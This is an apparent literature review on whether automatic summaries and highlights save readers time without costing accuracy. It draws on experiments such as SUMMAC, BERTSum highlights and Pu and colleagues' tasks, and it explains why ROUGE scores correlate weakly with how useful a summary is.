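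Poor highlights could do harm, but the evidence is patchier than the study's summary suggests. Only one comparison with plain text showed a significant loss of accuracy, for Amazon reviews when a third of the highlights were useful. For abstracts about online technology, people did significantly worse with no useful highlights than with all useful ones, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's in either case. For abstracts about older adults, accuracy did not differ significantly in any comparison.

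In a further analysis, Ramírez and colleagues separated neutral highlights from bad ones. For the abstracts about online technology, they calculated F1, a measure of how well the answers picked out the relevant papers, where 1 is perfect. F1 was 0.72 with plain text and between 0.68 and 0.70 with neutral highlights, so irrelevant marks did little harm. With bad highlights, it was between 0.18 and 0.55. This gap is large, although the researchers report no significance tests and the texts with bad highlights may also have been harder.

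Readers in the news experiment may have followed false leads rather than overlooked details. A highlighted sentence about the eruption would neither help nor mislead a reader who knew that all three articles mention it, but it would seem to confirm the match to a reader who had looked at only one. BERTSum's highlights may have done so much harm because shared facts are easy to mistake for evidence when the query also contains them.

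In their third experiment, Ramírez and colleagues used highlights from programs, including the first version of BERTSum. They highlighted only BERTSum's top sentence, which was useful for 38% of the abstracts about older adults, 43% of those about online technology and 56% of the Amazon reviews. They explain the low numbers much as Kim and colleagues explain theirs, by saying that such programs aren't trained for the particular question. BERTSum was particularly bad at finding details about who had taken part in a study, such as their age, but better at finding the study's objective, which authors state prominently.

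BERTSum's highlights did not significantly change individual workers' accuracy in any of the three sets. When the researchers pooled the answers, F1 was slightly lower than with plain text in every set, for example 0.89 against 0.94 for the Amazon reviews. The drop was much larger in the news experiment, perhaps because the tasks differed. Hard matching questions often had only one clue, whereas an abstract about older adults usually offers several, such as the title, the participants' ages or where they live, so a reader who misses one can use another.

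A program can produce bad highlights even when it is given the question. Ramírez and colleagues tried one designed for answering questions, and it looked for supporting passages even in papers that had none, where highlighting nothing would have been better. This matters for matching because most candidates lack the deciding detail, and a query-focused program may still mark whatever comes closest.

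### Why the highlights saved no time

Whether a summary saves time depends on how often people still open the document. Let d be the time a reader would spend on a document, s the time to read its summary, and p the share of documents the reader still opens. If readers start with the summary instead of the document, they spend an average of s + p·d per document. This is less than d only if p is less than 1 − s/d.

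Each Yarmouk article would take about 80 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, and a summary of three sentences, each of average length for the collection, would take about 16 seconds. Summaries would then save time as long as the reader opened fewer than four in five articles, which seems easy to achieve.

However, p depends on whether the summaries settle the question. If all three describe the same fighting in the same camp, a conscientious reader has to open every article, and the time per article becomes s + d, which is longer than with no summaries. Summaries also save far less time for people who would only skim the articles, and hurried people don't spend 80 seconds on each one. The control group took about 42 seconds on each hard question, or at most 14 seconds per article, since some of that time went to the query.

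Highlights also add work without removing any text. The reader has to compare each marked sentence with the query and decide whether to trust the selection. Each question in the news experiment had nine highlighted sentences, so an extra 0.8 seconds on each sentence would account for the entire seven-second delay on the hard questions.

People probably lost time when the highlighted text did not answer the question and they had to go back and search. This is only an inference from average times, but it would also explain why they were slower without being more accurate, if they gave up the search before they found anything. The colour alone was probably not the cause, because the easy questions had just as many highlights and the delay on them was under two seconds. Semantic highlights marked up to three sentences in each article for every sentence of the query, yet readers who saw them finished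 sooner than the control group.

Ramírez and colleagues found that people worked slowest when only a minority of the highlights were useful, which may help explain the delay. People were faster when none of the highlights were useful. For the abstracts about online technology, they then took a median of 18.5 seconds, compared with 32.5 for plain text. Ramírez and colleagues think these workers learned that the highlights were worthless and ignored them. When the highlights are mixed, people can neither rely on them nor ignore them, so they have to decide each time whether to trust them.

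In the news experiment, BERTSum's highlights were probably useful when the detail that decided the match was the main news and useless when it was a side issue. With only sixteen questions, readers had little chance to learn which highlights were useful.

### Do newer summarizers leave out less?

BERTSum can only copy sentences, whereas a current language model can combine facts from across a document and easily process an entire news article. This should help, but any summary has to leave out most of the source, and recent studies have found that language models often drop details that distinguish one document from another.

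Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as a finding about a stated number of patients that became a claim about patients in general, or a past-tense result that became a present-tense fact. Summaries by three of the most widely used models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Most often, the summaries left out a quantity or a limit on who the finding applied to.

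The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in human experts' summaries. Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely. Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that language models may draw broad conclusions because they rate sweeping statements as more credible than people do.

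Peters and Chin-Yee's measure is strict, since a change of tense alone counts as overgeneralizing, and they finished testing in March 2025, several generations of models ago. They also did not ask anyone to match documents. But overgeneralized summaries can make matching harder. If one trial tests a drug in women over 70 and another tests it in men with diabetes, two summaries that say only that the drug lowers blood pressure are broadly true but don't help someone find the trial in older women.

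Omissions are also common in summaries of medical records. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts, in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. For their own study, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital stays and used a program to list important-looking sentences that each summary left out. Two doctors reviewed the top ten sentences for each stay. For 24 of the stays, both doctors confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission. The lists contained no decoys, such as trivial facts, so we don't know how readily these doctors would have called any missing fact important.

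Readers are unlikely to notice such gaps on their own. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a suspicious reader can check an invented statement but has nothing on the page to check when something is left out. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still lack a condition, a quantity or a decision that the reader needs.

Software also has trouble detecting omissions. Karkehabadi and colleagues made 80 pairs of summaries that differed only in whether they included a particular fact, and tested how well various methods could identify the summary that lacked it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing method they tried scored 0.64. Their own method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, but it has to be told which fact to look for. It also reacts to rewording that doesn't change the meaning, and when they corrected for this, its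 scores fell to around 0.6.

Deciding which facts to look for may be the hardest part. In Lin and colleagues' study, doctors reviewed 250 missing sentences. At least one doctor considered 141 of them meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 71, even though they had the same records and summaries. Lin and colleagues propose that future versions of their program take account of who is asking and what the clinical question is.

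## In which tasks have summaries saved time without costing accuracy?

Summaries have worked best when people had to judge whether a document was about a given topic. In the largest trial of that task, professional analysts decided almost twice as fast from summaries as from full articles, and their accuracy hardly changed. People have also sorted news articles by subject much faster from summaries, with about the same accuracy. But when people had to answer specific questions about an article, summaries roughly halved the share of answers they got right.

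### Judging relevance to a topic

The large trial was SUMMAC, which the US government completed in May 1998. Sixteen companies and research groups entered summarizing programs, and 51 professional information analysts each spent 16 to 20 hours as readers. In the relevance task, Mani and colleagues gave 21 analysts a topic description and one text at a time, and asked whether the text was relevant to the topic. Analysts make this decision whenever a search returns more documents than they can read.

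The task had 20 topics, with 50 newspaper articles for each. A search engine had ranked all 50 among its top 200 results for the topic, so even the irrelevant ones probably had something in common with it. The articles ran from 300 to 2,700 words. An analyst saw each one in one of four forms:

- the full article
- a program's summary, of whatever length its developers chose
- a program's summary no longer than 10% of the article
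- the first 10% of the article, as a baseline

The programs had the topic description, so their summaries were query-focused. Most of the summaries consisted of passages copied from the article. Each summary replaced the article, and nobody told the analysts which of the two they were reading.

Assessors in TREC, a long-running series of search engine tests, had already judged the full articles, and their judgments served as the correct answers. Precision is the share of the texts an analyst called relevant that were relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant texts that the analyst identified. The F-score, 2PR / (P + R), combines precision P and recall R and is high only when both are high.

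| What analysts read | Seconds per decision | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 58.9 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Summary of any length | 33.1 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Summary of 10% or less | 19.8 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| First 10% of the article | 23.2 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The recall figures here are calculated from the counts of right and wrong decisions that Mani and colleagues report. Their recall column, which runs from 0.12 to 0.23, does not match those counts.

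Summaries that could be any length cut the time per decision by 44%, and the small drop in F-score was not statistically significant. The 10% summaries saved even more time but made analysts significantly less accurate. Precision barely varied, so summaries rarely led analysts to accept an irrelevant article. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from missing relevant articles. Analysts missed 41% of these when they read the full text, 44% with the longer summaries and 56% with the 10% summaries. Mani and colleagues took this as a sign that the summaries left out information about the topic.

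How much these misses matter depends on how many documents there are to check. Based on the times and counts, an analyst would correctly identify about 23 relevant articles an hour by reading full texts, 38 with the longer summaries, and 49 with the 10% summaries. Someone with thousands of articles and one afternoon might therefore do best with the shortest summaries, even though they would miss more than half of the relevant articles they got through. But an area chair choosing among three candidates for the last reviewer place on a paper can't make up for a miss by moving on to the next document.

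The longer summaries may have reduced accuracy slightly without the trial detecting it. The trial could detect only differences in F-score of about 0.10 or more, which is 15% of the full-article score. Each analyst also read 960 program summaries but only 20 full articles, so the full-text figures are less certain than the others.

The right answers were also open to dispute. When 14 analysts judged the full texts, pairs agreed on 69% of decisions on average, compared with 88% for TREC's assessors in an earlier test. Mani and colleagues suggest that the TREC assessors had more experience, or that their documents included more obvious cases. Analysts who read the full text were right 66% of the time, while calling every article relevant would have been right about 64% of the time. With so much disagreement about the answers, a small loss of accuracy from summaries could easily go unnoticed.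 The trial did detect the larger loss from the short summaries, though, so its result for the longer ones is still good evidence that any harm was modest.

The two shortest forms, the opening of the article and the passages that programs selected for the topic, allow a fairer test of whether it helps to give a program the topic, because they were about the same length and took analysts about the same time. The opening is a reasonable general summary, since newspaper articles usually begin with their main news, but the F-score was significantly higher with the programs' selections (0.53) than with the opening (0.42).

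*Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval* (Tombros and Sanderson, 1998) reported a similar result with 20 people, mostly postgraduate students. Each person received five search queries, each with a list of 50 *Wall Street Journal* articles, and had five minutes per query to find as many relevant articles as possible. One group saw the title and first few sentences of each article, while the other saw a query-focused summary of up to five sentences. Both groups could open the full text. The group with summaries was significantly faster and more accurate.

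Their simple program scored each sentence on features such as its position and whether it contained words from the title. It then added a query score of n²/q, where n is the number of query words in the sentence and q is the number in the whole query. Squaring n favours sentences that contain several query words. For a four-word query, a sentence with one of the words gains 0.25 and a sentence with three gains 2.25.

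Checking a claim against evidence is a similar task, with the claim as the topic. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* describes an experiment in which 200 people rated political statements on a six-level scale of truthfulness. Half could open full web pages as evidence, and half could open summaries that a language model had written to focus on the statement. Individual ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers 31% of the time in both groups. On average, the ratings of people with summaries were 0.03 of a level further from the professionals' ratings. The 95% confidence interval for this difference extends to 0.17 of a level, so any loss of accuracy was probably small.

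The benefit was also small. People took 23.7 hours to make 600 ratings with full pages and 20.5 hours with summaries, a saving of 13%. (The paper's conclusion reports nearly double the number of judgments in the same time, but its results show an increase of 15%.) Most people opened only one source for each statement, so summaries could save them little reading.

### Sorting documents by subject

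SUMMAC's other main task tested general summaries. Analysts had to put each article into one of five categories or decide that it belonged to none, and the summarization programs were not given the categories. Even with the full text, the analysts reached an F-score of only 0.50.

The summaries with no length limit saved no time. Analysts took 43.15 seconds per decision with them and 43.11 seconds with full articles, and the F-score was 0.50 for both. Mani and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps analysts stopped reading a full article once its subject was clear, in which case a longish summary would have saved them little time.

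Analysts took 25.5 seconds with the 10% summaries, a saving of 41%, and the F-score fell to 0.43. Mani and colleagues count this as a success because the drop was not significant. But the drop was not far below 0.09, the smallest difference they could detect, and recall fell from 0.45 to 0.34, which was right at the limit. These summaries clearly saved time, but we can't be confident that they did so without losing accuracy. We also can't compare them with the opening of the article, because a software fault gave every analyst the same 20 unhelpful openings.

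The choice of program made no significant difference in this task, but in the relevance task, F-scores for the summaries of any length ranged from 0.56 with one program to 0.72 with another. The two best programs in the relevance task looked for passages with wording similar to the topic description. This task had no topic description to compare with, so the programs more often used the article's first sentence.

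A later experiment had clearer success with sorting. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2024) gave 20 university students several tasks to do with either the full text or only a summary. Each text had one human summary and eight automatic ones, six from language models of the time, including GPT-3, and two from older programs that copied sentences. Pu and colleagues kept the summaries to similar lengths. No student saw more than one version of the same text, so nobody could answer from memory. The website recorded the time for each answer and did not allow searching within the text.

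In the sorting task, students chose which of 11 subject tags applied to each of 100 *New York Times* articles. Their average time fell from 73 seconds with full articles to 30 seconds with summaries. Accuracy was 88% with full articles, 89% on average with summaries, and 91% with human-written summaries. Pu and colleagues noticed that students tended to put more tags on the longer texts, and suggest that the extra information made it harder to judge the text as a whole.

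The accuracy figures may make the task look easier than it was, because they are consistent with scoring each of the 11 tags as a separate yes-or-no decision. Most tags don't apply to any given article, so under that method a student could score high largely by leaving tags blank, and a poor summary would lower the score only slightly. This matters little for the time saving, which is large, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that the summaries didn't reduce accuracy.

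### Rating how similar two articles are

In the one of their tasks most like matching, Pu and colleagues had students read two news articles, or summaries of both, and rate the articles' similarity from 1 to 4. Summaries cut the average time by 42%, from 38 seconds to 22.

Accuracy depended on who or what wrote the summaries. Pu and colleagues measured it by mean squared error, the average squared gap between a student's rating and the reference rating, so lower values mean greater accuracy.

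| What students read | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Full articles | 0.91 |
| Human summaries | 0.77 |
| BRIO (best automatic summaries) | 0.76 |
| GPT-3 | 0.85 |
| First few sentences (worst automatic summaries) | 1.43 |
| Average of all summaries | 1.02 |

Students' error in this task was on average 11% higher with summaries than with full articles, although the text of the paper says they performed better with summaries. Their error was lower only with the human summaries and those from three of the eight programs. The correlation between the students' ratings and the reference ratings was about the same for summaries as for full articles.

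Students rated the overall similarity of two articles, considering factors such as topic, events and tone, and the pairs ranged from unrelated to nearly identical. In a hard matching question, however, all the candidates are very similar to the query by that standard. A reader could rate the similarity of all three Calbuco articles accurately and still not know which one mentions the rivers.

### Answering specific questions

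Pu and colleagues also wrote four questions about each of 100 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. With the full article, students gave exactly the expected answer to 51% of the questions. With summaries, this fell to 24%, while the time for each set of four questions fell from 212 seconds to 88.

Most of the loss came from questions that students didn't try to answer. They attempted 89% of the questions with full articles and 48% with summaries. Of the questions they attempted, they got about 57% exactly right with full articles and 50% with summaries. So students often realized that the summary lacked the information they needed, and they would have known when to open the full article if they had been able to.

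Missing information is obvious when a reader uses a summary to answer a question such as "Who died?", but not when they are judging relevance or matching documents. In SUMMAC, a summary that left out an article's only relevant paragraph looked like a summary of an irrelevant article.

Another part of the experiment shows how much depends on the question. Pu and colleagues wrote a second set of questions about the same 100 articles, this time from the human summaries, and gave them to a different group of ten students. The effect of reading a human summary was reversed:

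| Questions written from | Exact answers with full article | Exact answers with human summary |
|---|---|---|
| The full article | 51% | 27% |
| The human summary | 32% | 54% |

Both rows used the same summaries. These helped with questions about facts that the summary's writer had chosen to include, but hurt with questions about the article as a whole. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, Pu and colleagues explain that part of the reversal comes from the marking, because a student with the full article might find a correct answer that wasn't in the summary and have it marked wrong. But marking can't explain the first row, where even carefully written human summaries lost almost half of the correct answers.

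Results for the automatic summaries did not improve with the second set of questions. Students who read them gave exact answers to 9% to 24% of those questions, depending on the program, compared with 32% for students who read the full articles. The programs often left out even facts that a person had considered important enough for a summary.

Each task had only ten students, all graduates in their twenties who read English as a second language. Pu and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences between summaries and full texts. The drop in question answering is too large to be due to chance, but the small improvements in sorting could be.

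### Collecting facts from many articles

All of these tasks involved one document, or one pair, at a time. Newsblaster, a Columbia University program, summarized groups of news articles about the same event. *Do Summaries Help?* (McKeown, Passonneau and colleagues, 2005) tested whether these summaries helped people gather facts from about forty articles.

The 45 participants, most of them students, worked on topics such as Hurricane Ivan and the fighting in the Iraqi city of Najaf. For each topic they had 30 minutes to answer three questions, using a web page with links to the articles. Only about half of the articles contained any answers. The page showed one of four things:

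- the headlines of the articles, with no summaries
- a one-sentence summary of each article and each group of articles
- a Newsblaster summary of about 200 words for each group
- a human summary of the same length for each group

The articles were always available, so nobody had to rely on the summaries. Because the time was fixed, any benefit would appear as better reports rather than faster ones.

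To score the reports, McKeown and colleagues gave each fact a weight equal to the number of other participants' reports that mentioned it. A report's score was the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible for that number of facts. Suppose the three most popular facts appear in 30, 20 and 5 other reports. A report that contains only the second and third totals 25 out of a possible 50, so it scores 0.5. This method doesn't require a single ideal report, but it rewards people for choosing the same facts as everyone else, and a useful fact that only one person found would have a weight of zero.

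| What participants saw | Average score, all four topics | Average score without the Geneva topic |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines only | 0.393 | 0.335 |
| One-sentence summaries | 0.398 | 0.376 |
| Newsblaster summaries | 0.438 | 0.427 |
| Human summaries | 0.439 | 0.403 |

Across all four topics, the differences in report quality were not significant (p = 0.38). McKeown and colleagues then removed one topic, the Geneva Accord, an unofficial peace plan for Israel and the Palestinians. Participants had complained that few of the articles were relevant, and the collection contained more opinion pieces than hard news. Without this topic, people with Newsblaster summaries wrote significantly better reports than people with headlines only. No other pair of conditions differed significantly.

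McKeown and colleagues had sensible reasons for removing the Geneva topic, but they decided to do so after scoring the reports, and the decision favoured the summaries. If each topic counts equally, the averages imply that people with only headlines scored about 0.56 on that topic and people with Newsblaster summaries scored about 0.47, so the summaries seemed to make those reports worse.

The benefit may not have come from the summaries alone. People in the headlines-only group saw one long list, while everyone else saw the articles grouped by event. Grouping would help anyone trying to find the right few articles among forty. The participant groups also came from three separate studies, so the people in them may have differed.

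Participants had to note where they found each fact. Those given Newsblaster summaries cited a summary 17% of the time, compared with 8% for those given one-sentence summaries and 27% for those given human-written ones. Most of the facts still came from the articles, so the summaries may have helped partly by showing people which group of articles to open. Participants liked the summaries, but the experiment offers only tentative evidence that they led to better reports.

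### When the reader is a language model

Search-engine researchers increasingly use language models instead of human assessors to judge relevance. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models could do this from summaries. GPT-4o wrote summaries of about 80 or 120 tokens without seeing the search query. Then GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, judged the relevance of both the summaries and the full documents in three TREC collections.

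GPT-4o judged relevance about as well from summaries as from full documents. Mohtadi and colleagues measured its agreement with human assessors by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a document was relevant at all, kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.52 across the collections, and using summaries changed it by less than 0.01 in each. When the researchers ranked competing search engines by these judgments, the order was also very close to the one human judgments produced.

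Llama was less reliable. On one collection, its kappa fell from 0.33 with full documents to 0.29 with the longer summaries and 0.22 with the shorter ones, but on another the summaries helped slightly.

General summaries seem good enough for judging relevance in these three collections, but the documents were already short. Two of the collections consisted of short passages, and documents in the third averaged only 363 tokens. An 80-token summary is more than a fifth as long as such a document, and these summaries were written to preserve names, dates and numbers. On the third collection, summaries cut the text the judging model had to process by 42%, though a model first had to process every document in full to write them.

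The result also doesn't show how summaries would affect people. A language model processes all of a short document regardless of time pressure, so a summary reduces the computation it needs. A person with three minutes to read three articles will skip parts of them, and a summary changes which parts they skip.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares these results for human readers with those from the 2023 news experiment by Kim and colleagues. Changes are relative to reading the full text without summaries.

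| Task | Did the summarizer know the topic? | Could people read the full text? | Change in time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging relevance (Mani and colleagues), summaries of any length | Yes | No | −44% | No significant loss |
| Rating claims (*Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*) | Yes | No | −13% | None |
| Sorting by category (Mani and colleagues), 10% summaries | No | No | −41% | Possible loss |
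| Sorting by tag (Pu and colleagues) | No | No | −59% | About the same |
| Rating similarity (Pu and colleagues) | No | No | −42% | Mixed |
| Answering questions about the article (Pu and colleagues) | No | No | −58% | Halved |
| Collecting facts (McKeown and colleagues) | No | Yes | Fixed time | Better, if one topic is left out |
| Hard matching questions (Kim and colleagues) | No | Yes | +17% | 10 points lower |

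The clearest difference is between tasks that depend on the gist of a document and tasks that depend on a detail. The gist is enough to sort an article under "sports" or "business", but not to answer most specific questions. The best evidence is the two sets of questions that Pu and colleagues wrote, because the articles and the human summaries stayed the same while the questions changed. Each hard question in the 2023 experiment depended on a single detail, which made those questions an extreme case.

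Giving the summarizer the topic helps when the reader needs something other than the document's main subject. SUMMAC's comparison of two equally short texts and Tombros and Sanderson's experiment both support this. The topic matters less in sorting, where documents are grouped by their main subject. Analysts who read SUMMAC's 10% summaries still missed many relevant articles, even though the summaries were made for the topic.

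It is harder to tell what difference it makes whether a summary replaces the text, because none of these studies showed people the same summaries both in place of the documents and alongside them. Replacing the text nearly always saved time. When the full text remained, Newsblaster's summaries may have helped, but BERTSum's highlights did harm.

The tasks also differ in whether people have to tell similar documents apart. An analyst can correctly call ten articles about the same event relevant without noticing any difference between them. General summaries might therefore help an area chair rule out obviously unsuitable candidates in a long, poorly sorted list, even if they are little use for choosing among the similar ones at the top.

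## Why does a high ROUGE score not show that a summary will help?

A ROUGE score measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. The calculation doesn't use the query or the other candidate documents, so it can't show whether the shared words would help anyone choose between documents. In experiments, ROUGE scores have correlated strongly with usefulness when people answered questions about an article, but only weakly when they judged an article's relevance, sorted it by subject or compared it with another.

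### How to calculate ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced the ROUGE ("Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation") scores in *ROUGE* (2004). Researchers most often report ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

ROUGE-1 counts single words. Let M be the number of words that the summary and the reference share, counting a repeated word only as often as it appears in both. If the reference has r words and the summary has s words, then:

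- recall = M / r
- precision = M / s
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2M / (r + s)

Recall is the share of the reference that the summary covers, and precision is the share of the summary that matches the reference. F1 combines them, so a program can't get a high score just by writing a very long summary.

ROUGE-2 uses the same formulas but counts pairs of neighbouring words. For ROUGE-L, M is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

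### A higher score for the less useful summary

Suppose a person has summarized an article like the one about the Calbuco volcano in twelve words: "volcano erupted twice authorities issued red alert river levels rose residents left". Summary A is the first seven words, and summary B is the last five.

| | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "volcano erupted twice authorities issued red alert" | 7/12 = 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
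| B: "river levels rose residents left" | 5/12 = 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Summary A scores higher than summary B on every version of ROUGE. But if all the candidate articles report the eruption and the alert, and only one reports the rivers, a reader needs B to identify the match, because A fits every candidate.

A is also longer than B, which explains its higher score. If we cut A to its first five words, its ROUGE-1 score falls to 0.59, the same as B's, even though one summary answers the question and the other does not help answer it.

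This example favors ROUGE because the reference mentions the rivers. The person who summarized the real Calbuco article left them out. If the reference stopped after "red alert", A would score a perfect 1 and B would score 0. Adding the sentence about the rivers to a summary would then lower its precision, and so its F1.

ROUGE scores also don't reliably reflect meaning. "Volcano erupted twice authorities issued no alert" is false, but it scores 0.63, more than B, because it shares six of its seven words with the twelve-word reference. "Thousands fled as streams swelled" would identify the right article about as well as B does, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

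### BERTSum's scores

BERTSum, the program that produced the summary highlights in the 2023 experiment, had excellent ROUGE scores for its time. The table shows Liu and Lapata's 2019 results on the CNN/DailyMail collection, with F1 multiplied by 100. The last column comes from their test in which people answered questions after reading only the summary.

| Source of the summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readers' score on questions |
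|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences chosen to match the human summary | 52.59 | 31.24 | 48.87 | |
| BERTSum | 43.25 | 20.24 | 39.63 | 58.9 |
| NeuSum, an earlier program | 41.59 | 19.01 | 37.98 | 42.2 |
| SUMO, an earlier program | 41.00 | 18.40 | 37.20 | 41.7 |
| A similar program without BERT | 40.90 | 18.02 | 37.17 | 37.8 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.42 | 17.62 | 36.67 | 42.5 |

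A program picked the sentences in the top row using the human summary as a guide, yet even they score only 31 on ROUGE-2. About 52% of the word pairs in the human summaries don't appear in the articles, so no program that copies sentences could match them. BERTSum's score of 20 is therefore better than it looks. But it is high partly because BERTSum was trained on labels chosen to maximize ROUGE-2.

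The same program scores best on ROUGE and in the last column, but the two measures otherwise have little in common. BERTSum beat the first three sentences by less than 3 points on ROUGE-1 and by 16 points in the reader test. The program without BERT beat the first three sentences on all three ROUGE scores, yet readers scored almost 5 points lower with its summaries than with those sentences. The reader test used only 20 articles, so the 5-point difference may be due to chance. But developers often report ROUGE gains of a point or less as progress, and these results give little reason to think that readers would benefit from such a gain.

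### Comparing ROUGE with people's decisions

Dorr, Monz and colleagues (2005), in *A Methodology for Extrinsic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, tested directly whether ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is. Ten native English speakers judged whether news stories were relevant to a given event. There were three events from 1998, with 20 stories for each, all found by a search engine. Everyone judged each story in three forms:

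- its original headline, with an average of 53 characters
- a summary that someone had written for the experiment, with an average of 72 characters
- the full text

Dorr and colleagues needed a way to decide which judgments were right. Earlier trials such as SUMMAC had used a gold standard, a set of answers from trained assessors, but SUMMAC's analysts agreed only weakly with one another (kappa 0.38). *Task-based evaluation of text summarization using Relevance Prediction* (Hobson, Dorr and colleagues, 2007) argues that there is no single correct judgment, because relevance depends on what each reader believes. If a reader rejects a summary that the assessors would have accepted, the summary may be bad, or the reader may have a different idea of what is relevant.

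Their solution, Relevance-Prediction, compares a reader's judgment of a summary with the same reader's judgment of the full text. The score j is 1 if the two judgments agree and 0 if they don't, and Relevance-Prediction is the average of j over all the summaries:

Relevance-Prediction = (sum of j) / (number of summaries)

This resembles ordinary browsing, where people use a headline or a short extract to guess whether they themselves would want the full document.

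When people judged a story from its human-written summary, they agreed with their own judgment of the full text 81% of the time and with the gold standard 68% of the time. For headlines, the rates were 76% and 67%. Judging a story took an average of 4.6 seconds from a summary or headline and 13.4 seconds from the full text. So even one line was often enough for people to reach the same decision as they did from the full text, in about a third of the time.

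Relevance-Prediction measures consistency rather than correctness. Someone who called everything relevant would score 100%, and so would someone who misunderstood the event the same way both times. People also always saw the full text last, so their earlier judgments could have influenced the final one. Dorr and colleagues looked for this effect in a trial with four people and found almost none, but four people are too few to rule it out. The measure suits tasks in which relevance is a matter of opinion, but counting right answers makes more sense when a matching question has only one.

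To calculate ROUGE, Dorr and colleagues had people write three reference summaries for each story. They measured the correlation between ROUGE-1 and people's judgments, on a scale where 1 means the two rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. To reduce noise, they also averaged the results over groups of two or four stories.

ROUGE's correlations with usefulness ranged from 0.06 to 0.31 when usefulness was measured with Relevance-Prediction, and from −0.10 to −0.01 when it was measured with the gold standard. None was statistically significant. The highest, for headlines in groups of four, came from only 15 data points, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be significant. The correlations did become positive with Relevance-Prediction, as Dorr and colleagues emphasize, but even if the correlation of 0.31 weren't due to chance, it would mean that ROUGE accounted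 for about a tenth of the variation in usefulness.

The details of the judgments make the weakness of ROUGE clearer. The table covers the human-written summaries.

| Judgment from the summary | Judgment from the full text | Share of judgments | Average seconds on the summary | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Relevant | 42% | 4.2 | 0.270 |
| Relevant | Not relevant | 6% | 4.6 | 0.273 |
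| Not relevant | Relevant | 13% | 13.8 | 0.259 |
| Not relevant | Not relevant | 39% | 1.9 | 0.272 |

Summaries that led people to reject a relevant story had almost the same average ROUGE-1 score as summaries that led them to the right decision. The averages differed by about 0.01, while individual scores typically varied by 0.13 around the average, so nobody could have used the scores to pick out the misleading summaries.

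Wrong rejections also took 13.8 seconds, as long as reading the whole story took. They made up 13% of the judgments but took about 39% of the total time people spent on the human-written summaries. Dorr and colleagues suspect that people reread these summaries and kept changing their minds. The readers in the 2023 experiment may have lost time in a similar way.

Headlines led to 117 wrong rejections, compared with 77 for the human-written summaries, a significant difference. Some headlines, such as "There he goes again!", contained almost no information. But a story about a coalition government in Cambodia had the headline "Cambodians hope new government can avoid past mistakes". Dorr and colleagues point out that the words "hope" and "mistakes" aren't in the story, but a reader could still work out from the headline what it was about. They conclude that ROUGE may be a poor guide to summaries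 written in new words. Current language models write nearly all their summaries this way.

People wrote all the short texts in this experiment, so it doesn't show how well ROUGE would detect the faults of automatic summaries. Those faults may be more obvious, such as leaving out the main event. If so, ROUGE scores could correlate more strongly with usefulness than they did here.

### Where ROUGE does follow usefulness

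Pu and colleagues did test automatic summaries, and found much higher correlations in one of their tasks. Students used summaries from eight programs to answer questions, tag articles by subject and rate the similarity of two articles. The researchers then compared the students' performance with 14 automatic scores. The table gives the correlations for ROUGE. Where there are two figures, they show the range across different ways of marking the students' answers.

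| Task | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions written from the human summary | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Answering questions written from the full article | 0.89–0.95 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Tagging by subject | 0.51–0.56 | 0.23–0.29 | 0.33–0.40 |
| Rating similarity | 0.40–0.48 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.22–0.29 |

Some of the agreement in the top row arises because the questions came from the same human summaries that ROUGE used as references, so a program that reproduced more of a reference would include more of the answers. But the correlations were almost as high for questions written from the full article, so this can't be the whole explanation. Answering factual questions depends on names, numbers and other specific words, and ROUGE scores a summary by the words it shares with the reference.

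ROUGE-1 predicted performance on the tagging and similarity tasks better than the other two versions did, but none of the ROUGE correlations for these tasks was significant. The correlations are also very uncertain because they are based on only eight programs. A correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. In the tagging task, accuracy ranged only from 88% to 90% across the programs, so there was little difference in usefulness for any score to predict. The similarity task is better evidence against ROUGE because there was a larger difference to predict, with the average squared error nearly twice as large for the worst program as for the best.

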